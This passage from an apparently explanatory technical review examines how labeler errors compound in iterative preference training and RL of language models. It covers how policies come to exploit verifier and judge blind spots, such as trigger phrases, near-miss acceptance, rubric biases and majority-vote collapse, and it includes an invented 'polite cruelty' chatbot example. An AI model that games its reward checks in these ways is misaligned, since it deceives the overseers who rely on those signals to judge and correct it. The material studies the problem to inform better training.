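Pan and colleagues also tried self-generated negatives while keeping the best answers as the preferred ones. The current policy wrote the negatives as training went on, and no labeler checked whether they were bad. They compared this with simply imitating the preferred answers. Their ordinary DPO runs, with the worst static answer as the negative, provide a third comparison:

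| Training with the same preferred answers | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no negatives | 35.8% | 18.7% |
| Static negatives (worst answer) | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Self-generated negatives | 37.6% | 19.0% |

Self-generated negatives did slightly better than the fixed set on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, and neither did much better than using no negatives. The fixed-set row comes from a separate experiment, so small differences mean little. Even so, this is about the closest the evidence comes to comparing the two sources with everything else held fixed.

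A short calculation shows why these self-generated negatives added so little. If training pushes down every answer in proportion to how often the policy writes it, the pushes cancel on average:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of a policy's possible answers always sum to one, so they can't all fall together. Using a plain sample of those answers as negatives therefore doesn't push the policy in any overall direction. In DPO, the effects cancel only approximately, because the weights of the pairs change during training. Self-generated negatives become informative when a labeler selects only some of the policy's answers. The labeler's selection, including its mistakes, then determines what the policy learns from them.

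In another experiment, Pan and colleagues did select among the policy's samples before using them. Mixing 10% of this self-generated data into the static pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and using 20% gave no further improvement. With lower-quality preferred answers, the gain was only about 2 points. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that negatives hardly matter, but they fit the calculation because the added samples had been selected.

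### When the policy writes both answers

The preferred answers in those experiments mostly came from other models, so imitating them could teach the policy something new. In *self-rewarding* training, the policy is its own labeler. It writes several answers, scores them, and learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair, so no outside source supplies a better answer for it to imitate.

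Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared several versions of this on Llama-3.1-8B. (This is a different group from the one that measured the effects of negatives in GRPO.) After four rounds, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 8.7% |
| Fixed answer from the dataset | Current policy's answer | 8.9% |
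| Fixed answer from the dataset | Current policy's lowest-scoring answer | 9.8% |
| Current policy's highest-scoring answer | None (imitation) | 6.6% |
| Current policy's highest-scoring answer | Current policy's lowest-scoring answer | 19.9% |
| Current policy's highest-scoring answer | Lowest-scoring answer from the current or initial policy | 25.7% |

Here, with the policy's best answers as the preferred ones, adding its worst answers as negatives raised the final win rate from 6.6% to 19.9%. The change from imitation to DPO may account for some of that gain, but it makes sense that negatives would matter more in this setting. Imitating an unfiltered sample of the policy's own answers teaches it nothing on average, for the same reason that training it to make such a sample less likely teaches it nothing. The policy therefore has to learn from the difference between answers that score well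 and answers that don't.

That difference shrinks as training goes on. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers in each round of ordinary self-rewarding training, and the gap between the scores shrank ninefold. As the policy improved, its worst answers improved too, and its answers became more alike. Wang and colleagues also show that as the model's internal representations of a preferred and a rejected answer converge, the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel, so training on the pair has little effect on the policy.

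To keep the gap open, the method had the current policy and the initial one each write seven answers to every prompt. The current policy scored all fourteen, and the lowest-scoring answer became the negative. A temporary copy of the policy, trained one step ahead, also wrote an answer, which became the preferred one if it scored higher. Without the length correction, the full method won 29.4% of comparisons, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training. With the correction, the figures were 27.9% and 19.9%.

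An ablation, in which they left out the temporary copy, isolates the change to the rejected side:

| Round | Negatives from the current policy only | Negatives from the current or initial policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 19.9% | 25.7% |

In round one, the current policy is the initial policy, so the two versions differ only in whether the negative is the worst of seven answers or the worst of fourteen. That made a difference of about one point. The lead grew to 7 points in round three, which suggests that the older policy's answers helped because they were worse, not just because there were more candidates.

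So the most recent negatives aren't always the best ones. But this doesn't quite show that a fixed set is better, because the initial policy wrote new answers to new prompts in each round. Its answers also became negatives only when they scored lower than all of the current policy's answers.

Pan and colleagues found that widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers stayed the same. Most of what their model learned came from the preferred answers. But even their narrowest gaps were clear, and they note that a model learns nothing from DPO if the preferred and rejected answers come from the same distribution. Self-rewarding training moves toward that situation with each round.

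The AlpacaEval gains may overstate the improvement, because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to filter the examples from which the policy learned to score answers and as the final judge. Tests with answer keys avoid this problem and showed smaller gains. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with ordinary self-rewarding training and to 56.3% with the full method. A large gain would be unexpected there because the training wasn't aimed at mathematics, but these scores at least don't depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

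Self-rewarding rounds can also, in theory, make up for a poor starting model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the starting model's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The reward in the proof is the log-probability that the policy assigns to an answer, so the policy becomes more confident in its own favorite answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee better answers, because a policy that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly confident. Zephyr's results suggest that a poor start can persist, although PairRM was the labeler there. After two self-generated rounds, Zephyr was still 14 points behind the version that had started with static data.

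### One round against two

Xu and colleagues measured what a second round adds to pairwise CRINGE, their version of the CRINGE loss for preference pairs. In round one, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 pairs labeled by people. The resulting policy then answered 20,000 new prompts, and a reward model labeled the new pairs. For round two, they went back to the original model and trained it on the old and new pairs together. A language model judged the answers against those of an older OpenAI model, and the win rates are averages over three runs:

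| Loss | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CRINGE with good and bad labels | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

All three losses benefited from the second round. Xu and colleagues restarted from the original model for that round, but they used up to three times as many pairs and many new prompts. They didn't include a version trained on 20,000 additional static pairs, which would be needed to credit the gain to self-generated data.

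They also tested the losses on repetition, which a program can detect exactly. The starting model, GPT-2 Medium, produced about 15 repeated three-word sequences per response, compared with 0.9 in human text. For the first round, the same model wrote both responses in each pair. The negative came from ordinary decoding and contained a repeat, and the preferred response came from a decoding method that blocks repeats.

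One round reduced repeats to 1.4 per response with pairwise CRINGE and to 1.2 with the original version. That removed more than 95% of the excess over human text, so a second round had little repetition left to remove. The second round did increase the overlap with human responses, which Xu and colleagues used as a rough measure of quality. After one round, the original version had fewer repeats than pairwise CRINGE but also less overlap with human text, slightly less than even the untrained model. Even a detector that identifies repetition perfectly doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the response.

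### When the labeler is poor

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the true quality of an answer, so researchers use a judge model to estimate it. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, set up a simulation in which the true preferences are known. They used a "gold" reward model to define which answers were better, relabel a set of human preference data, and later evaluate the trained policies.

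They then compared two ways of using the same data to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The first was ordinary DPO on the static pairs. The second used the pairs to train a separate preference model, which then labeled self-generated data for three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt for a third of the prompts, and the preference model picked the best and worst answer to each. They also repeated the experiment after randomly flipping some of the original labels. The figures below are average win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred answers.

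| Labels flipped | Static pairs | Self-generated, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, and even with 30% of the labels flipped, self-generated rounds overtook static training by round three. With 45% flipped, each self-generated round made the policy worse. By the end, it won only 17% of comparisons with its starting model, while the policy trained on static pairs won 52%.

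Random flips alone shouldn't do this, because at this rate they weaken the training signal without reversing it. The result with static pairs is consistent with this. In the loop, though, the labels came from a preference model trained on the noisy data. Once trained, that model repeats the same mistakes whenever the policy writes the same kind of answer. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers also selects for extreme scores, whether or not they are accurate. This is probably how random errors in the original data became systematic errors in the loop.

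Labeler quality also explains much of the loop's advantage when the labels are clean. The labeler had learned from the same pairs used in static training, so in principle the loop had no additional information about preferences. But Zhang and colleagues found that the labeler, a separate preference model, judged new answers more accurately than the preferences implied by the DPO policy's own probabilities. When they labeled answers with those implied preferences instead, the final win rate fell from 72.7% to 66.8%.

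They also used the better preference model without generating any new answers. It estimated how likely each static answer was to be the preferred one, and the policy trained on these probabilities along with the original labels. This reached 68.0%, about halfway from static DPO to the full loop. As with Zephyr and the answers from Llama-3, much of the apparent benefit of self-generated data came from something else, in this case the better preference model.

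### What happens over twenty rounds

Two to four rounds is a short run. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports a 20-round experiment on classifiers, although people wrote the difficult examples. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 statements about ten short texts. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a classifier that stayed the same throughout, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers kept updating.

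The workers fooled the unchanging classifier at a roughly constant rate, but they fooled the updated one less and less often. Real failures should become rarer in a language model's loop for the same reason. Statements written to fool a model were also slightly harder to label. Additional crowdworkers checked every statement, and people disagreed about these a little more often. The researchers threw out the disputed statements, but an automatic loop with a single labeler keeps such examples in the training data.

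## Why would the labeler's errors take up more of the data each round?

When the loop works, the policy fails less often each round. A frozen labeler still flags acceptable outputs at roughly the same rate, so false alarms make up a growing share of what it flags. This would happen even if the policy never adapted to the labeler. Separately, failures that the labeler misses enter the data as good examples, and training may then make them more common. This selection effect can occur even if the share of false alarms doesn't grow.

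### Rarer failures make each flag less reliable

Let $f$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are real failures. As before, the labeler raises false alarms on a share $a$ of acceptable outputs and misses a share $m$ of failures. Out of all outputs, $(1-f)a$ are false alarms and $f(1-m)$ are failures that the labeler catches. The share of false alarms among the negatives is therefore

$$\frac{(1-f)\,a}{(1-f)\,a + f(1-m)}$$

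If $a$ stays fixed while $f$ falls toward zero, this share approaches 1. It passes one half when $(1-f)a = f(1-m)$. If the labeler misses few failures, this happens when the failure rate has fallen to about the false-alarm rate. For example, if a labeler flags 2% of good outputs and misses 5% of failures, 8% of its flags are wrong when the policy fails 20% of the time, and 68% are wrong when the policy fails 1% of the time. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, since most positive results can be wrong even if the test is good.

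Real labelers catch some kinds of failure much better than others. In this invented example, the labeler's blind spot is polite cruelty. The chatbot that answered the complaint about the deaf neighbor writes open insults in 8% of its replies, and the labeler catches 95% of them. Another 2% of its replies are cruel but polite, like "People like that shouldn't be allowed to live alone," and the labeler catches only 10% of them. The other 90% are fine, but the labeler flags 2% of them, mostly because they mention deafness. In 10,000 replies, it flags 760 insults, 20 polite cruelties and 180 good replies, so 19% of the negatives are false alarms.

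Suppose a few rounds of training cut insults to 0.8% of replies and change nothing else. In the next 10,000 replies, the labeler flags 76 insults, 20 polite cruelties and 194 good replies, so 67% of the negatives are now false alarms. Polite cruelty is as common as before, but it makes up 71% of the model's failures, up from 20%.

The chatbot has improved, and the labeler has not become worse. The labeler is right about 96% of replies both times, so you can't tell from its overall accuracy that most of its flags are now wrong. Wrong flags can be this common in practice. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected were correct.

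People who train search engines know a version of this problem. Their negatives are passages that don't answer a query, and the most useful are those the current model wrongly ranks near the top. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, explains that looking for such passages, especially with the model as it trains, also turns up passages that do answer the query but that nobody labeled as relevant. Training then penalizes the model for correctly ranking those passages near the top.

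### What the extra false alarms do to training

The 67% applies only to the newest batch. The loop that Adolphs and colleagues used keeps its old examples, so if the two batches are the same size, the old insults bring false alarms down to 30% of the pooled negatives.

Methods that build pairs lack this protection unless they also keep old pairs, because every new pair must include a negative even when no candidate is bad.

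GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every reply receives the same reward. With eight replies per prompt and the same error rates on every prompt, 55% of the groups in the first batch contain at least one flagged reply, compared with 21% in the second. When only one reply in a group is flagged, it still counts as much as the other seven combined, and in the second batch it is usually a good reply flagged by mistake.

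This can do lasting harm if the false alarms follow a pattern. If the labeler flagged good replies at random, the pushes away from them would mostly cancel, weakening the signal without teaching the policy to avoid any particular kind of good reply. In the example, though, the false alarms mostly fall on replies that mention deafness. Those pushes don't cancel, and they make up a growing share of the signal from the negatives.

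### When missed failures become good examples

Suppose that after more rounds, training has cut insults to 0.1%. The labeler passes nine out of ten polite cruelties as good replies, and imitating them has raised their frequency to 6%. The policy has also learned to mention deafness less, so the labeler's false-alarm rate has fallen to 0.5%.

| Share of all outputs, unless stated | Start | Later | Later still |
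|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (95% caught) | 8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Polite cruelty (10% caught) | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| All real failures | 10% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| Outputs the labeler flags | 9.6% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, as a share of flags | 19% | 67% | 40% |
| Polite cruelty, as a share of failures | 20% | 71% | 98% |
| Real failures, as a share of outputs that pass | 2.4% | 1.9% | 5.5% |

From the second-to-last column to the last, the number of outputs the labeler flags falls by more than half, while real failures more than double. Anyone who watched only the flag rate would conclude that training was still working.

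The share of false alarms falls from 67% to 40%, but the labeler is frozen, so it hasn't improved. The share falls because the policy has stopped writing many of the good replies that the labeler misjudges. Egashira and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when their checker rejected correct answers in English and one model learned to answer in Chinese. Most of the labeler's errors used to be among the negatives, and most are now among the good examples.

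The arithmetic effect is strongest in the middle column, yet the outputs that pass include a slightly smaller share of failures than at the start. False alarms can come to make up most of the negatives while the policy improves. The last row rises only because failures in the labeler's blind spot have become more common.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated selection in a setting simple enough for proofs. Their model is a linear regression, a formula that predicts a number from other numbers. In each round the model generates data, a fixed verifier accepts or rejects each data point, and the model retrains on the accepted points. The verifier has its own estimate of the right formula and accepts points close enough to what that estimate predicts. Yi and colleagues prove that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing,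 the model converges to the verifier's estimate, so it reaches the true formula only if that estimate is correct.

This happens even though the verifier's range of acceptable formulas includes the true one. In a simplified case with a single number, the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and it accepts anything from −1 to 3. A model that starts at the truth generates values scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier rejects 16% of them for being too low and almost none for being too high, so the accepted values average 0.28. The retrained model generates values around 0.28, and the same lopsided filtering moves the average in small steps to 0.47, then to 0.60, and eventually to 1.

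A model that starts far from the truth may improve at first, because filtering removes random scatter before the verifier's bias has built up. With a mildly biased verifier, performance then levels off or declines. A stricter verifier gets the model to the wrong answer sooner. Two or three good rounds are therefore weak evidence of where the loop will end up.

### Do missed failures outgrow correct outputs?

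The rise from 2% to 6% in the example was an assumption. The labeler rewards polite cruelty and good replies equally, and good replies are far more common, so it isn't obvious why polite cruelty would take up more of the data each round.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when missed failures gain on correct outputs. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training with automatic verifiers.) They divide a policy's outputs into three groups: correct outputs $G$, missed failures $H$ (they call these "hacks") and rejected outputs $N$. Let $p$ be the probability that the labeler accepts an output, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Then

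$$p_H = pq, \qquad p_G = p(1-q)$$

The reward depends only on $p$, not on how $p$ divides into correct outputs and missed failures. Training can still change that division as a side effect.

To track that side effect, Moya and colleagues use the log-odds of $q$:

$$z = \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p_H}{p_G}$$

This rises exactly when $q$ rises. For each group $S$, let $s_S = \nabla \log p_S$ be the change in the policy's parameters that raises the group's log-probability fastest. Training moves the parameters along $g = \nabla p$, the direction that raises acceptance fastest, so the log-odds change at the rate

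$$\dot z = (s_H - s_G)\cdot g$$

It remains to write $g$ in terms of the three groups. Accepted outputs are either correct or missed failures, and the probabilities of all three groups sum to one. Differentiating these two statements gives

$$g = p\,[(1-q)s_G + q s_H], \qquad g = -(1-p)s_N$$

Multiply the left equation by $1-p$ and the right one by $p$, and add them:

$$g = p(1-p)\,[(1-q)s_G + q s_H - s_N]$$

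Substituting this into the rate for $z$ and collecting terms gives the result:

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

If the bracket is positive, missed failures gain on correct outputs.

Moya and colleagues call the term with $q$ the *hack bias*. It is never negative. Missed failures make up a share $q$ of the accepted outputs, so they contribute the same share of the push toward accepted outputs. The more common they are, the more training reinforces them. While they are rare, this term is tiny.

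The other term is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*, which can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor missed failures over correct ones. Suppose training can adjust only how polite the chatbot is, and average politeness is 0 for rejected replies, 1 for good replies, and 2 for cruel replies that the labeler passes. The bracket is then $(2-1)(1-0) + q(2-1)^2 = 1+q$. Making the chatbot more polite moves it from insults toward good replies, then past them toward polite cruelty. If the cruel replies had an average politeness of 0.5, the bracket would be $-0.5 + 0.25q$, which is negative for every possible $q$, and good replies would gain instead.

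So a small blind spot can grow mainly through leakage, which depends on what its failures have in common with good outputs.

The opposite extreme is a policy that can adjust each output separately. With one output in each group, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so missed failures gain only if $q$ is above one half. Whichever accepted output is already more common increases its lead. Under this model, polite cruelty in the example would become less common relative to good replies.

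That conclusion changes if there are many good outputs. Suppose a policy has 12 different correct replies, each with a probability of 5%, and one stock reply that fools the labeler, with a probability of 10%. Together, the correct replies are six times as likely as the stock reply. But the same equation now has a leakage of −1/12 and a hack bias of $\tfrac{13}{12}q$, so the stock reply gains whenever $q$ is above 1/13, and here $q$ is 1/7. It gains because it is more common than any single correct reply. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a similar winner-take-all effect for GRPO, in which the most common of several equally rewarded kinds of answer eventually displaces the others. They apply it to correct answers, but failures that the labeler misses earn the same reward.

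Even when $q$ rises, the policy may still be getting better, because acceptance rises too. The probability of a correct output changes at the rate

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

and it falls only if the shift toward missed failures outweighs the gain in acceptance. Moya and colleagues simulated this with a simple learner that makes one choice in each situation. When 10% of the accepted choices were wrong at the start, acceptance and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell. At 50%, it fell throughout.

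The equation assumes that the labeler is frozen and accepts every correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, with no penalty for drifting from the original policy. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples and takes larger steps. The result also holds only at a single moment, because the directions $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ change as the policy does, so a blind spot that is growing now may stop growing later.

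The derivation assumes that the labeler raises no false alarms, so it describes selection alone. Moya and colleagues note that with false alarms, the equation still holds among accepted outputs if $G$ includes only the correct ones that pass. But total correctness can then also fall because training removes correct outputs that the labeler rejects. Both losses occur in the chatbot example, where politely cruel replies become more common and helpful replies about deafness disappear.

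### When the drift should not occur

**Random errors.** If errors are random, every failure has the same chance of passing, and there is no blind spot for the policy to move into. For GRPO with random errors, Rad and colleagues derive how the failure rate changes over time:

$$\dot f = -\eta\,\frac{1-a-m}{\sigma}\,f^2(1-f)^2$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\eta$ is the learning rate. As long as $1-a-m$ is positive, failures shrink toward zero, and labeling errors affect only how long that takes.

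False alarms slow the end of training. Without them, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. With them, it falls as $1/t$, so cutting failures by another factor of ten takes ten times as long instead of about three. This happens because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. The spread normally shrinks as failures become rare, which gives the last failures extra weight. Random false alarms keep the spread from shrinking, so the last failures don't get that extra weight.

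In a run of fixed length, slower learning still produces a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments with random errors, models trained with $1-a-m$ at 0.3 finished at 14.6% to 16.0% accuracy, compared with 20.8% with clean labels. The 14.6% result came from the labeler that missed more failures. Such a model has learned less, but its remaining errors needn't be concentrated in any blind spot.

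The labeler's errors in judging the policy's outputs have to be random. The results of Zhang, Zhou and Cai with flipped labels suggest that random errors in the labeler's training data aren't enough.

**The policy may never reach some blind spots.** In Rad and colleagues' model, a kind of output with zero probability never gains any. Language models give every output some probability, but it can be too small to matter. If a policy would write a certain failure in one reply in a million and each round samples 20,000 replies, the failure has about a 2% chance of appearing in a given round.

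That chance can grow, because training on other outputs also changes the probability of this one. Egashira and colleagues looked for what makes the difference by giving their arithmetic checker different blind spots. Each version accepted any answer that contained a certain sequence of three tokens, the trigger. They then measured the trigger's *conditional advantage*,

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

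where $S$ is the set of outputs containing the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage an output would have under a perfect checker. $C$ is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others.

Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded because training on genuine successes made them even rarer before the policy could exploit them. Those with a positive conditional advantage could spread because they became more common along with correct answers. This resembles leakage, and it suggests that the blind spots to worry about are those whose triggers are more common in good work. Polite phrasing is probably more common in good replies than in bad ones, so a blind spot for polite cruelty could spread from a small start, while one for insults in Latin probably wouldn't.

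How reliably the error occurs matters too. Gupta and Joshi describe another of these experiments, in which the checker wrongly accepted a triggering answer only half the time, and the policy didn't learn to exploit the error.

**A labeler that improves as fast as the policy** could keep its errors from taking up more of the data, and the false-alarm formula shows how much improvement that requires. In the example, the labeler catches one-eighth as many failures once the insults decline. To keep false alarms at 19% of the negatives, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.23%. It would also have to start catching polite cruelty, which would otherwise still pass as good data.

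A frozen labeler may reject a smaller share of wrong answers as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot.

The obvious response, retraining the labeler on the policy's latest outputs as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi did, can fail. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show how in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. In iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy's outputs become the reward model's next training data, so the policy influences what the reward model will reward later. Some outputs shift the reward model toward overrating more outputs like them. Ordinary training ignores this influence and makes the policy produce more of whatever the current reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model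 on those outputs can then reinforce the error.

Correct labels on those outputs may not solve the problem. In their simulations, Gauthier and colleagues trained the reward model on the true value of each output, and the policy could still exploit it. In tests with small neural networks, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the real goal. Such a model can't fit every case, so correcting it in one place may make it worse in another. The labeler therefore needs enough capacity, as well as fresh, accurate labels, to stay accurate as the policy changes.

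### What happens with static negatives instead

If developers reuse the first batch of negatives from the example in every round, false alarms stay at 19% of the batch because nothing new enters it. Missed failures can't multiply through the data either, because the policy's own replies are never fed back as good examples.

The batch becomes less relevant because insults make up 79% of it, and the policy soon stops writing most of them. If polite cruelty became more common for some other reason, training on the batch would do little to counter it, since only 20 of the 960 examples are politely cruel.

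*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranked 4,134 fixed preference pairs by how much they could teach the policy after 50, 150 and 250 training steps. The correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5, so a pair that was useful early on was often not useful later. *PolicyLong* (2026) found something similar when training models to handle long texts, where no labeler is involved. Its static data targeted places where the original model was unsure what came next. The model resolved many of these during training, and the static data became increasingly easy compared with data built from the current model.

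Labeling errors can also count for more as training proceeds, because DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate its two responses. Correctly labeled pairs tend to agree with one another, so the policy separates them quickly, while a mislabeled pair conflicts with the others and keeps its weight for longer. Suppose 19% of the pairs are mislabeled, and training has raised the margin of the correct pairs to 3 while the mislabeled ones are at −1. By the DPO formula, the mislabeled pairs then supply 78% of the total weight, though they are still only 19% of the data. They keep a disproportionate share at least until the policy memorizes them too.

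## Has the drift been measured?

The drift has been only partly measured. Some studies found that a labeler became less reliable as the policy changed, while others looked for this and didn't find it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a labeler errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce those errors. But almost all the error rates they collected were measured on fixed sets of outputs, so they can't show drift.

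### Labelers that became less reliable

A labeler can lose accuracy because the policy's mistakes become harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. One of these models, Qwen2.5-72B, is the verifier described in the last section. It rejected 68% of wrong answers to mathematics problems when they came from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% when they came from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison uses only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so a difference in problems doesn't explain the drop. Even if Qwen2.5-72B never rejected a correct answer, the difference $1-a-m$ available to training would be a quarter as large for the stronger model.

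Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. Stronger models are more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, which produces a tidy solution with a wrong answer.

The false alarms also followed a pattern, with Gupta and Joshi reporting a rate of 49% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Without an answer key, a labeler tends to check a solution against its own, which is often wrong on hard problems. This would matter more over time in group-relative training. Once the policy reliably solves the easy problems, their groups give no training signal, so the remaining signal comes from the problems on which the labeler raises the most false alarms.

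These are different models, though, and a few hundred training steps may change a policy much less than the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed single policies through training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. Another language model acted as the labeler, deciding which criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the answers really met the criteria that the labeler had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

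| Labeler | Questions | Agreement with the three models before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker labeler, the policy's reward kept rising, but its score from the three stronger models soon leveled off. Wrong credits on the medical questions rose almost equally for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

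Part of this increase may be the arithmetic effect from the last section, this time among accepted outputs. When a policy runs out of criteria it can learn to actually meet, a larger share of the new credits will be mistakes, even if the labeler's error rates stay the same. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a medical benchmark not used in training. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger labeler was still improving at the end.

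The three reference models may share blind spots, so they are an imperfect check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar errors that their combined votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

The wrong credits became more common, but the policy apparently didn't converge on a single blind spot. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these credits. In 36%, the labeler accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required one. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both labelers, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

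A better labeler also can't enforce criteria that the rubric leaves out. Gupta and Joshi report that after the policy was trained with the stronger labeler, judges who used the rubric preferred it to the original model, but judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78% of the prompts. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

### When the policy votes on its own answers

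The sharpest measured decline comes from majority-vote training, in which the policy acts as its own labeler. It answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) compared these labels with the true answers throughout training. In one run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct labels fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, training on about 17,000 problems collapsed at around step 1,000.

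At first, a vote can label most answers correctly even when it picks the wrong winner. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which only 37% of the winning answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the individual labels were. Suppose two of eight answers give the same wrong number and the other six are wrong in different ways. The vote wrongly accepts the two and correctly rejects the six, so 75% of the labels are correct. Training then makes the winning answer more common. Once all eight answers agree on it, the vote wrongly accepts them all, and none of the labels are correct.

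In some runs, accuracy over the whole dataset fell almost to zero. Growing agreement alone can't explain this. Some winning answers were correct at the start, so the policy must also have switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

Collecting more votes made training collapse sooner. With 32 answers per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it took 220. With eight or fewer, the policy stayed stable for the whole pass through the data. He and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to the stronger push that a more confident majority gives.

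They also tried rewarding the policy's confidence directly, but both ways of measuring confidence introduced a preference that nobody had intended. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made the policy repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

### Errors planted on purpose

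Egashira and colleagues built errors into a labeler, so they could measure those errors exactly. They trained two models on sums of long decimals, for which a program can compute the right answer. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Then they gave the checker various defects and tracked its error rates on 256 new answers at every step. The percentages below are the ones Gupta and Joshi quote, and the corresponding figure for a perfect checker is 85.6%.

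| Defect in the checker | What happened to real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Errs at random | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Leveled off early |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite opening | Leveled off at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain programming term | Fell to 0.6% |

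The systematic false alarms did little lasting damage because the policy avoided them by dropping the format that the checker rejected. After that, it learned normally.

Accepting near misses stalled the training. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost all of the policy's wrong answers, because the policy had learned to get close to the right number. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the policy had nothing more to learn from.

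The two word triggers had such different effects because the policy learned a style of answer along with each word. After the polite opening, it wrote ordinary working that was mostly correct. With the programming term, it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output. These program-like answers tended to be wrong, and Egashira and colleagues' measure of conditional advantage captures this difference.

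The error rates of these checkers before training did not always predict which would do more harm. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. At the start, it accepted fewer wrong answers than a version that allowed near misses on both sides, but it did more harm, especially to the larger model, probably because it pushed every estimate in the same direction.

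Results were similar when researchers planted defects in judge models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added biases to a model that scored answers against rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

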